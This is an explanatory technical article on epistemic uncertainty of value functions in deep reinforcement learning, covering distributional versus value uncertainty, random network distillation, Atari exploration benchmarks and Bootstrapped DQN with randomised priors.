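# Epistemic uncertainty of value functions in deep reinforcement learning

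## What it means to be uncertain about a value function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game or the readings of a robot's sensors. It takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Many agents choose actions by estimating, from limited experience, how much reward each will bring in the long run. The epistemic uncertainty of a value function is the part of the agent's uncertainty about these estimates that comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more.

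In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the value of every state and action, including those on which it has no data. We cannot tell from an estimate alone how much evidence supports it.

### Values and how an agent learns them

The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects from some point on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward two steps away, for example, is multiplied by γ². *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the effect with a short corridor in which the agent is rewarded only for entering the last cell. With γ at 0, only the step into that cell has any value. With γ at 0.9, the value falls by a tenth for each extra step, so the agent prefers the shortest route.

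The Q-function is the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a policy π:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

"Value function" is the general name for this and for the similar quantity that depends on the state alone. The Q-function obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value one step later:

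$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

*s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the policy takes there. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a training rule. After each observed step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(*s*, *a*) a little towards r + γQ(*s′*, *a′*), the TD target. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the critic computes the estimates, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target, treating the target as a fixed number. Murphy notes that the rule converges under suitable conditions if the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, but can diverge with a neural network. Because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, an error in that estimate also affects the training of estimates for the states that lead there.

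### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the outcomes themselves, which more data does not reduce. A gambler tossing a coin of unknown bias faces both, knowing neither how often the coin lands heads nor how the next toss will fall. By Murphy's approximation, if half the tosses come up heads, the standard deviation of the gambler's belief about the bias is roughly √(0.25/N) after N tosses. That is 0.05 after a hundred tosses and 0.005 after ten thousand. The standard deviation of a single toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, stays at 0.5.

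The return varies from one attempt to the next because the environment, and often the policy, involve chance. The value is the average return over all that chance, so, like a coin's bias, it is a fixed number that the agent doesn't know. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct but computationally demanding way to express this uncertainty. The method repeatedly draws an environment from a probability distribution over those compatible with the data and calculates the policy's expected return in it. The spread of the results is the value uncertainty, which vanishes as data accumulate and the candidate environments converge.

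An agent that averages its candidate environments into one before measuring how much outcomes vary can no longer separate ignorance from chance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* that the average can be random even when every candidate is deterministic. For example, suppose a door always leads to the same one of two rooms, but the agent doesn't know which. In the averaged environment, this door looks the same as one that leads to either room at random. If the agent opened the door once, it would learn where the door always leads in the first case, but very little about where it will lead next time in the second.

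### Why the spread of returns is a different quantity

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. The spread of that distribution measures randomness in the returns, not the agent's uncertainty about their mean. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. As tosses accumulate, a proper posterior over the probability of heads concentrates around 0.5, while the distributional estimate settles into two spikes, at 0 and 1.

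Osband and colleagues also prove that confusing uncertainty about a value with the spread of returns can reduce reward. Their example uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Suppose an agent has full information about two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the second always gives 0.9. The agent is certain of both averages, so correct Thompson sampling takes the second action every time. An agent that samples from the distribution of returns instead will draw a 1 for the first action half the time and choose it, losing 0.4 on average each time it does. The average loss is therefore 0.2 per step, or 200 after a thousand steps, and it continues at the same rate forever because there is nothing left to learn. A rule that favours actions with a high upper limit fails in a similar way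 if the limit covers returns instead of values. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) observe in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that the agent then keeps choosing whichever action has the noisiest outcomes.

The learned spread is also an unreliable measure of chance alone. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines a common version in which the network predicts quantiles of the return, the levels below which given fractions of outcomes fall. Away from the training data, the quantiles are poorly determined, and errors in them change the variance between them. On unfamiliar inputs, the spread therefore mixes chance with epistemic uncertainty in unknown proportions.

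Distributional methods are still useful. They have scored well on Atari video games, though Osband and colleagues considered the reasons unclear in 2018. They also show how outcomes vary, which matters when a decision-maker wants to avoid bad luck as well as bad averages, as in medical treatment. Some methods combine this variability with epistemic uncertainty. *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) reports better stability and sample efficiency on Atari games and a driving simulator from combining the two than from using either alone or simply adding them. Schmitt and colleagues use a model of returns as the first step towards estimating epistemic uncertainty, because how much the observations reveal about the mean depends on how noisy they are. The second step is to work out how far the model's parameters could vary and remain consistent with the data.

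### One step ahead or all the way

One-step epistemic uncertainty, which some authors call myopic uncertainty or novelty, concerns only the immediate reward and next state for the current state and action. Value uncertainty concerns the whole expected return, so it also includes what is unknown about later steps.

A three-state chain, adapted from an example in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the two can differ. Action *a* leads from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3. The agent has taken *a* many times in every state and knows that its reward is always zero. In s3, the agent can also take action *b*, which it has never tried. In s3, either action ends the episode. The agent's belief about the reward for *b* has a standard deviation of 1, and the discount factor is 0.7.

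Consider a policy that takes *a* twice and then *b*. Since *a* pays nothing, the Bellman equation gives

$$Q(s_1,a) = 0.7\,Q(s_2,a) = 0.7^2\,Q(s_3,b) = 0.49\,Q(s_3,b)$$

Multiplying an uncertain quantity by a constant multiplies its standard deviation by the same constant, so the value of *a* in s1 has a standard deviation of 0.49. This is despite the agent having taken *a* in s1 many times and being able to predict the next step perfectly. For a policy that also takes *a* in s3, this value has a standard deviation of zero.

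| State and action | One-step uncertainty | Value uncertainty, policy takes *b* in s3 | Value uncertainty, policy takes *a* in s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, *a* | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| s2, *a* | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| s3, *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s3, *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Value uncertainty therefore depends on the policy as well as on the state and action. A policy that takes *b* in s3 half the time gives 0.245 at s1, because the Q-function averages over the policy's choices. The discount factor also determines how much an unknown payoff affects uncertainty at earlier states. Ten steps before the untried action, a factor of 0.7 leaves about 3% of the original standard deviation, and a factor of 0.99 leaves about 90%. If the payoff of *b* is fixed, trying *b* once removes the uncertainty at s1 without another visit to s1.

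Novelty can also mislead in the opposite direction, when something is new but the agent already knows its value. Osband and colleagues consider options whose average reward is a weighted sum of *d* features with unknown weights. An agent can learn the weights from a number of measurements roughly proportional to *d*, and can then calculate the value of options it has never tried. An agent that seeks novelty continues until it has covered the space of options, which at a resolution of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^*d* measurements. With ten features and a resolution of 0.1, that is ten billion. The example is deliberately simple, and the two approaches are more evenly matched in practice. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), finds that curiosity-like rewards, including novelty bonuses, can help greatly where rewards are rare but can hurt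 in ordinary tasks, because they change what the agent is trying to achieve. Methods based on uncertainty improve exploration in most environments, but good uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain in complex ones.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary TD training does not carry uncertainty backwards. Osband and colleagues show this with a state that leads to another for certain, without reward or discount, so that the two have the same value. Suppose the agent's belief about the second state has mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. A network represents the first state's value as a separate random quantity with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and training minimises the expected squared gap between the two. For independent quantities that gap is

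$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$$

The minimum lies at μ₁ = μ₂ and σ₁ = 0. Training finds the right mean but reduces the uncertainty to zero, although the first state's value is as uncertain as the second's. The error comes from treating the two values as independent when each hypothesis about the second state implies one about the first. An ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same problem, can preserve this dependence if each network learns from its own TD target. The spread of their predictions then serves as the estimate of uncertainty. Many ensembles also add a prior function, a fixed random network, to each member so that predictions stay different where data are missing. Schmitt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had reached no consensus on how to measure value uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning. In September 2026, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions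 for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al.) still described existing deep estimates as brittle and inconsistent.

### What an agent does with the number

Suppose an agent has estimated the values of two actions. The first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the second a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. An agent that ignores uncertainty takes the first. Several other rules use both numbers:

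- **Optimism** scores each action by its estimated value plus a multiple of its uncertainty. With a coefficient of 1 the scores are 11 and 12, so the agent takes the second action. If the action disappoints, the agent has at least learned something, and its score will fall.
- **Pessimism** subtracts the same multiple. The scores are 9 and 6, and the agent takes the first action.
- **Thompson sampling** draws one value for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the higher draw. If the beliefs are independent and bell-shaped, the second action wins about 38% of the time, which is also the probability that it is truly the better one.
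- **An uncertainty limit** makes the agent decline any action whose standard deviation is too high. A limit of 2 rules out the second action. A limit of 0.5 rules out both, and the agent must hand over to a person or a fallback system.

Optimism and pessimism differ only in the sign of the coefficient on the standard deviation, so Luis and colleagues, in their work on epistemic variance, build one algorithm for both. It maximises the mean value plus λ times its standard deviation, with λ positive for exploration and negative for learning from fixed data. The size of λ matters too. In the example, the optimistic choice switches from the first action to the second at a coefficient of 0.5. The choice also depends on how good the uncertainty estimate is. If the agent put the second action's standard deviation at 1.5 instead of 3, that action's optimistic score would be 10.5, and the agent would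 never try it.

These rules are shortcuts. An ideal agent would plan over its own future beliefs, accounting for what it might learn from each action, but Murphy describes that calculation as intractable in general. In problems with many steps, a Thompson sampling agent needs to draw one hypothesis about the environment or the value function at the start of an episode and follow it to the end, so that its actions form a coherent plan. Following such a plan over many steps to reach something informative is called deep exploration.

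In all the problems that call for these rules, the important gap in the data may lie several steps ahead. In exploration, many deep agents still rely on small random changes to single actions, which can take time exponential in the number of steps to find a reward, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues note. If success needs twenty correct choices in a row and each is a coin flip, it comes about once in a million attempts. Value uncertainty gives the agent a reason at s1 to head for the untried action in s3, whereas one-step uncertainty gives it none until it reaches s3, unless another mechanism passes the signal back. An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot try new actions. Its policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, some of which are high only by mistake. Many of those are out-of-distribution actions, which the data do not cover in the current state. No new experience will correct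 the errors, and the TD targets spread them to earlier states, so the agent needs to know which estimates to distrust. For safety, the agent has to recognise the problem while it can still decline the task or hand over control. Zanger and colleagues test this by letting agents reject tasks at the first state of an episode. The dataset covers most of the tasks, but the policy that collected it handled some of them badly, and an agent that tries to do better has to go beyond the data at some later point. The first state looks familiar whether or not the agent will have to do this, so one-step uncertainty there is not enough to tell it which tasks to refuse.

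## Random network distillation: one-step novelty as a reward

One-step uncertainty can still guide a plan of many steps if the agent receives it as a reward. An agent that earns a small bonus for each unfamiliar state can learn the long-run value of those bonuses, just as it learns the value of points in a game. It then heads for places that lead to new states, even when the next few steps are familiar. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), one of the best-known deep-learning versions of this approach.

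### From visit counts to prediction errors

In an environment with few states, the agent can count its visits to each one and pay itself a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. This shrinks at the same rate as the gambler's uncertainty about the coin. In a video game, plain counting fails because most screens appear at most once. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used a pseudo-count instead. A density model assigns a screen the probability ρ before it trains on that screen once more, and ρ′ afterwards. If the screen had appeared N̂ times among n̂, these would be N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving for N̂ gives

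$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If observing a state once more raises its predicted probability from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count and the bonus are both about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is about 0.1.

Curiosity methods reward the agent for prediction error. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a network predicts features of the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is its squared error. The weakness is that random events attract the agent. A television showing static produces prediction errors forever, so the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching it. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this "noisy TV" problem in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Their setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next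 step would take it across. With a curiosity-style bonus, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms.

RND gives the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it:

1. Before training, create a target network *f* with random weights and freeze it. It turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent meets.
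3. Pay the predictor's squared error on each new observation as a bonus, on top of the game's own reward:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

The target network is random, so its outputs are arbitrary. The predictor learns to match them on the observations it is trained on, so its error is low on familiar observations and tends to be high on unfamiliar ones.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the capacity or information to predict the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data is epistemic uncertainty in the sense that matters here. RND removes the randomness and the capacity problem, the latter because the predictor could in principle copy the target exactly, but imperfect training still adds to the error.

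The bonus would disappear from states the agent has never seen if the optimiser were good enough to make the predictor copy the target everywhere. Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training did not do this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and the error on unseen images of that digit fell as its share of the training data grew.

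### A separate value function for novelty

Each bonus depends on a single observation, but the agent also learns to anticipate future bonuses. The return is a sum of rewards, so it splits into a part from the game (extrinsic) and a part from the bonuses (intrinsic). Burda and colleagues give the critic a separate output for each part, V_E and V_I. Each output learns from its own returns, and their sum is the value that guides the policy. If a series of familiar rooms usually leads to a new one, V_I is high throughout the series, and the agent becomes more likely to enter it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size.

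The split lets the agent treat the two kinds of reward differently. The novelty return continues after the player dies, whereas the game return stops. An agent that dies jumping towards an unexplored room therefore loses the time it takes to get back, but not all its future novelty reward. The game return has to stop at death because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The two returns can also have different discount factors. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart, and at a distance of 300 steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves 5% of a reward's value, while a factor of 0.999 leaves 74%. Raising the factor for game rewards to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising the factor for novelty as well made them worse.

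The second output did not help by itself. When both returns stopped at death, a single combined output did slightly better than two separate ones. Letting the novelty return continue past death increased the number of rooms the agent found but left its average score about the same.

V_I predicts how much novelty the policy will meet, based on bonuses the agent has already received, so it is also not a measure of value uncertainty, which is how wrong the estimated game values might be. In the three-state chain, the agent did not know the reward for action *b* in s3. RND bases its bonus on observations, and *b* ends the episode without showing the agent anything new, so neither the bonus nor V_I would draw the agent towards it. Adding up bonuses along a path can also overstate the uncertainty of the total, because independent errors partly cancel.

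### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. RND reached a mean score of 8,152. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with the curiosity-style bonus. The previous best result was 3,700, and the human average was 4,753. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, consistently found more than half the rooms.

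But RND rarely finished the level. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND can handle local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods.

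Scores have since risen far beyond this. By 2019, Go-Explore, which returns to saved positions and explores from there, had reached 400,000 points, according to Taïga, Fedus and colleagues in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). Agent57, which also used novelty rewards, was the first deep agent to beat the human average on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, but Hao and colleagues note that it needed several orders of magnitude more play than people do.

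Two methods from 2026 have the best results in their categories, and neither rewards its policy for RND novelty. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report the best scores on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture without game-specific knowledge. Their method runs many copies of the game with random actions. Copies that die restart from the surviving position with the highest score, and RND error breaks ties, which are common where rewards are rare. A later stage trains a policy on the paths found. The search needed about a tenth of the interactions that standard novelty-reward agents use. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy on novelty is inefficient because the reward keeps changing as the agent learns. However, their method has to reset the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a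 physical machine.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that does not use resets. Wayfarer learns skills that last many steps and carry it between weakly connected parts of a game. It then chooses among these skills and ordinary actions to maximise the game's reward. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, Wayfarer has the best results on ten difficult games, with some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

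### Unfamiliar but not uncertain

Osband and colleagues have a more basic objection to density-based bonuses. Their example is again a linear bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent chooses among options whose average reward is a weighted sum of features *x* with unknown weights. They compare the agent's uncertainty about the expected reward with a bonus based on how often it has seen similar options, and find that the bonus does not track uncertainty about the best action.

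A small case shows why. Suppose there are two features, the agent's initial belief about each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The agent measures the option (1, 0) 99 times. Its standard deviation for the first weight falls to 0.1, while the second stays at 1. For any option, the standard deviation of the expected reward is now

$$\sqrt{0.01\,x_1^2 + x_2^2}$$

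The option (3, 0) is far from anything the agent has tried, so a density bonus based on distance would be large. But the agent can predict that option's reward well, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The option (1, 0.5) is much closer to the data, yet its standard deviation is 0.51. The bonus therefore sends the agent to the option it would learn less from. Since the problem has only one step, looking further ahead would not help.

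This example is a stronger objection to density models than to RND. If the target and predictor were both linear, training on (1, 0) would teach the predictor the target's first weight, and its error at (3, 0) would fall to zero. RND can therefore give the right answer when its networks generalise in the same way as the reward. But the agent does not learn how to generalise from the task, because the predictor is trained to match random numbers.

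Osband and colleagues also tested a bonus in a task where only one long sequence of moves earns a reward. They gave the agent the true visit count for every state, so it had no counting error. The agent still did much worse than an ensemble with prior functions, whatever the size of the bonus. One explanation they offer is that such bonuses are inefficient at carrying uncertainty back over many steps.

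### Sixty games instead of one

Papers proposing a new bonus often also changed the learning algorithm and the length of training, and most concentrated on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues compared the bonuses under the same conditions by adding RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count to Rainbow, an improved deep Q-learning agent, and running each version on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. They also included Noisy Networks, which explore by adding learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights. They followed common practice and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

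The table gives their scores on the seven games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore, with one of the two pseudo-count versions.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
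| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −36 | −16 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat ε-greedy, though RND was little better than the older pseudo-counts. The bonuses had no such advantage on the other six games. Across all 60 games, they helped in some and hurt about as much in others, and only Noisy Networks gave a clear overall improvement. Neither retuning RND and the CTS pseudo-counts on five other games nor training for a billion frames changed the conclusion, although RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge with the longer training.

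The learning algorithm is part of the explanation. Without a bonus, the algorithm that Burda and colleagues used scored 0 on Venture and 105 on Private Eye. Rainbow with ε-greedy scored 1,592 and 26,039 with about a tenth as many frames. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may partly substitute for a bonus. It replays important transitions more often, so the agent can learn from a rare event without revisiting it many times.

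In this comparison, Taïga and colleagues added RND's bonus to the game's reward and deliberately left out the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with the bonus. This is a fair test of whether RND's bonus is better than others, but a complete RND agent, which treats novelty separately from the game's reward, might have done better.

Later results on Montezuma's Revenge are mixed. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that several bonuses, including RND and a new count-based one, performed about equally on the standard game. When the game randomly repeated the agent's actions more often, the count-based bonus did better than RND. This suggests that making the prediction problem deterministic does not fully protect RND from noise in the environment. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a bonus that rewards improvement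 in prediction instead of prediction error. Its agent achieved a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### When novelty is worth seeking

A novelty bonus wastes effort when it leads the agent to explore something that the agent could already tell makes no difference to its choices. For example, a delivery robot could get a bonus for looking at posters it has never seen, even though they don't affect its route. Similarly, Burda and colleagues observed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. They suspect these dangerous situations kept producing bonuses because they were rare in the agent's experience.

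Seeking novelty makes sense when an agent has never found a reward and has no reason to prefer one unexplored area to another, since any of them might be valuable. The design of the environment can also make novelty a good guide to rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who keeps finding new rooms will usually pick up points on the way. Novelty is also a reasonable goal for an agent that has to collect data before its task has been chosen. Mhammedi and Cohan cite theoretical work showing that, in environments small enough for a table of states, exploring without any reward can prepare an agent well enough to plan efficiently later.

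### RND error as ensemble disagreement

For years it was unclear what RND's error measured, although Burda and colleagues had pointed out a similarity to ensembles whose members have prior functions and all learn to predict zero. In February 2026, *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, by Zanger, Wu and colleagues, proved an exact relationship between these three for infinitely wide networks.

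The proof uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which describes how much a training step on input *x′* changes the network's output at *x*. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. If the network starts as the function f₀ and trains until it fits the labels *Y* at the inputs *X*, its final output is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

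The members of an ensemble share the same labels and differ only in f₀. Their disagreement at *x* is therefore the spread of

$$f_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1} f_0(X)$$

This is the part of the random starting function that the data have not corrected. The labels no longer appear in it. In RND, the predictor starts as a random function u₀ and its labels are the outputs of the target network, *g*(*X*). Its final error is

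$$u_\infty(x) - g(x) = d(x) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1} d(X), \qquad d = u_0 - g$$

This is the same expression with *d* in place of f₀. Since u₀ and *g* are independent random networks of the same design, *d* has twice the variance of f₀. Half the expected squared RND error therefore equals the variance of the ensemble. An RND model with K outputs matches an ensemble of K + 1 networks in the same way, with much less computation.

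An ensemble's variance is not generally that of a Bayesian posterior, because the covariance of the random starting functions differs from Θ. Zanger and colleagues correct this by building a special target from the gradients of the predictor's initial output. The variance of the error then becomes

$$\Theta_{xx} - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}$$

which is the exact posterior variance for an infinitely wide network whose prior covariance is Θ. The error of each output is a random draw from this posterior, centred on zero. Adding it to an estimate of the mean gives a posterior sample, which is what Thompson sampling requires.

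These results assume infinitely wide networks trained to convergence in infinitely small steps, using the whole of a fixed dataset. Real networks learn new features as they train, which the theory excludes, and an exploring agent's data change constantly. In a small numerical check with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues found that the gap between RND error and ensemble variance shrank as the networks grew wider, a trend already visible at practical widths.

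The equivalence also requires all the ensemble members to have the same labels, as they do when predicting an immediate reward or the next state. When each member learns a value function from its own TD target, members that disagree about later states have different labels for earlier ones. In the three-state chain, a well-calibrated ensemble of this kind would stay uncertain about the value of action *a* in s1 under the policy that then takes *b*, however often the agent had visited s1, whereas RND's error there would fall towards zero.

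## Bootstrapped DQN with random priors: acting on a sampled value function

Ensembles with separate TD targets came into deep reinforcement learning as a way to approximate posterior sampling, a method for small environments. A posterior sampling agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments consistent with its data. Before each episode, it draws one environment from this distribution and follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it observed. In the three-state chain, the untried action *b* would have a positive reward in about half of the sampled environments. In those episodes, the agent would go to s3 and take *b*.

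This is Thompson sampling applied to whole environments. It explores well, but the agent has to solve a complete environment before every episode, which is usually intractable in large problems. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) removes that step by sampling a value function directly.

### Noise that data average away

Their algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration, adds a random number *z* to every stored reward and then fits a value function to the altered data. It works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and has tried action *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times. If the prior is weak, the sampled value with *h* + 1 steps left is

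$$\tilde Q_{h+1}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_i + \max_{a'}\tilde Q_h(s'_i,a') + z_i\Big)$$

If each *z* has variance *v*, the average over *n* tries has variance *v*/*n*. With *v* = 1, the noise shifts the estimate by about 1 after a single try and by about 0.1 after a hundred. The sampled value at the next state also contains noise, so uncertainty about later steps also affects the estimates for earlier ones. The algorithm has to keep the same *z* for a given transition throughout the calculation, because with fresh noise at each stage, optimistic and pessimistic guesses about the same action would partly cancel as values are passed back to earlier steps.

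The agent takes the action with the highest sampled value at every step of the episode. To show that this is efficient, Osband and colleagues bound the regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy. For one episode from state s₀ under the agent's policy π, the regret splits into two parts:

$$\big(V^* - \max_a \tilde Q(s_0,a)\big) + \big(\max_a \tilde Q(s_0,a) - V^\pi\big)$$

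V* is the best achievable value, and V^π is the value the agent's policy earns. With enough noise and a high enough prior mean, the sampled value is on average at least as high as V*, so the first part, V* minus the sampled value, is at most zero on average. The second part, the sampled value minus V^π, is the gap between what the agent expected and what it gets. This gap equals the sum of the one-step errors along the path the agent takes, and those errors shrink as the agent revisits the path. An agent that overestimates a plan therefore either earns the reward or gathers data that corrects the estimate.

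Summed over all episodes, the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$H\sqrt{SAT}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for episodes of *H* steps, *S* states, *A* actions and *T* steps in total. The average loss per step therefore falls as 1/√T. The number of episodes needed for near-optimal behaviour grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas learning all the transition probabilities takes data that grow with its square. The proof covers only environments with a table entry for each state and action, and averages over a particular prior on their transitions and rewards. Osband and colleagues describe it as a sanity check for an algorithm meant for larger problems.

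### Deep Sea

The standard test for this kind of exploration is Deep Sea, a grid of *N* rows and *N* columns. The agent starts in the top left cell and drops one row per step, so each episode lasts *N* steps. At each step it also moves left or right, but which of its two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell, and the agent has to learn this. Moving right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/*N* per step, and moving left gives 0. The only positive reward is 1, for moving right in the bottom right corner. The agent can reach that corner only by moving right at every step, which gives a total return of 0.99, while every other policy gets zero or less.

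An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability (1/2)^*N*, so it needs 2^*N* episodes on average. Mostly following the current estimates and occasionally acting at random does not help, because the agent learns from the penalties for moving right to prefer left. Seeking immediate information also fails, because once the agent knows what both actions do in the first cell, moving right there incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new at that step.

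In the 2017 version of the problem, the corner holds either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1, with equal probability. An optimistic agent assumes it holds the reward and moves right wherever it knows how. It learns the way through at least one more cell of the diagonal in each episode, so it learns the whole route within *N* episodes. An agent that acts on exact posterior samples assumes the reward in only about half of its episodes, so it takes up to about twice as long.

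| Exploration method | Expected episodes, N = 20 | Expected episodes, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| Optimism | up to 20 | up to 50 |
| Sampled value function | up to about 40 | up to about 100 |
| Random actions | about 1 million | about 1 quadrillion |
| Immediate information only | may never succeed | may never succeed |

Osband and colleagues found that posterior sampling over environments had the lowest regret on a 10-by-10 grid. Their randomised value functions came second, ahead of UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm designed for small environments.

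### One head per episode

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, had by then brought the idea to neural networks. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that stores its experience in a memory and trains on random batches from it. DQN normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its TD target uses the highest estimate at the next state. Refitting a network to newly altered data before every episode would take too long. Bootstrapped DQN instead trains *K* value functions side by side:

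1. Build a network with shared lower layers and *K* separate output branches, or heads. Give each head different random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one head at random. Take the action that this head values most, at every step, until the episode ends.
3. Store each transition with *K* random flags, one per head, each set to 1 with probability *p*. A head trains only on the transitions flagged for it. This imitates the statistical bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting a model to resampled data.
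4. Train each head towards its own TD target, computed with an older copy of its weights, θ⁻:

$$y_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Separate targets let uncertainty about later states spread to earlier ones. Suppose three heads value the untried action *b* in s3 at −1, 0 and 1, and all three have learned that *a* gives no reward. Each head passes back the larger of its two values. With a discount factor of 0.7, the value of *a* in s1 is then 0 for the first two heads and 0.49 for the third, so an agent following the third head has a reason to leave s1 and try *b*. If all the heads learned from the average estimate of *b*, which is 0, they would all value *a* in s1 at 0 and the agent would have no such reason. The choice between shared and separate targets also matters for agents that learn from fixed datasets.

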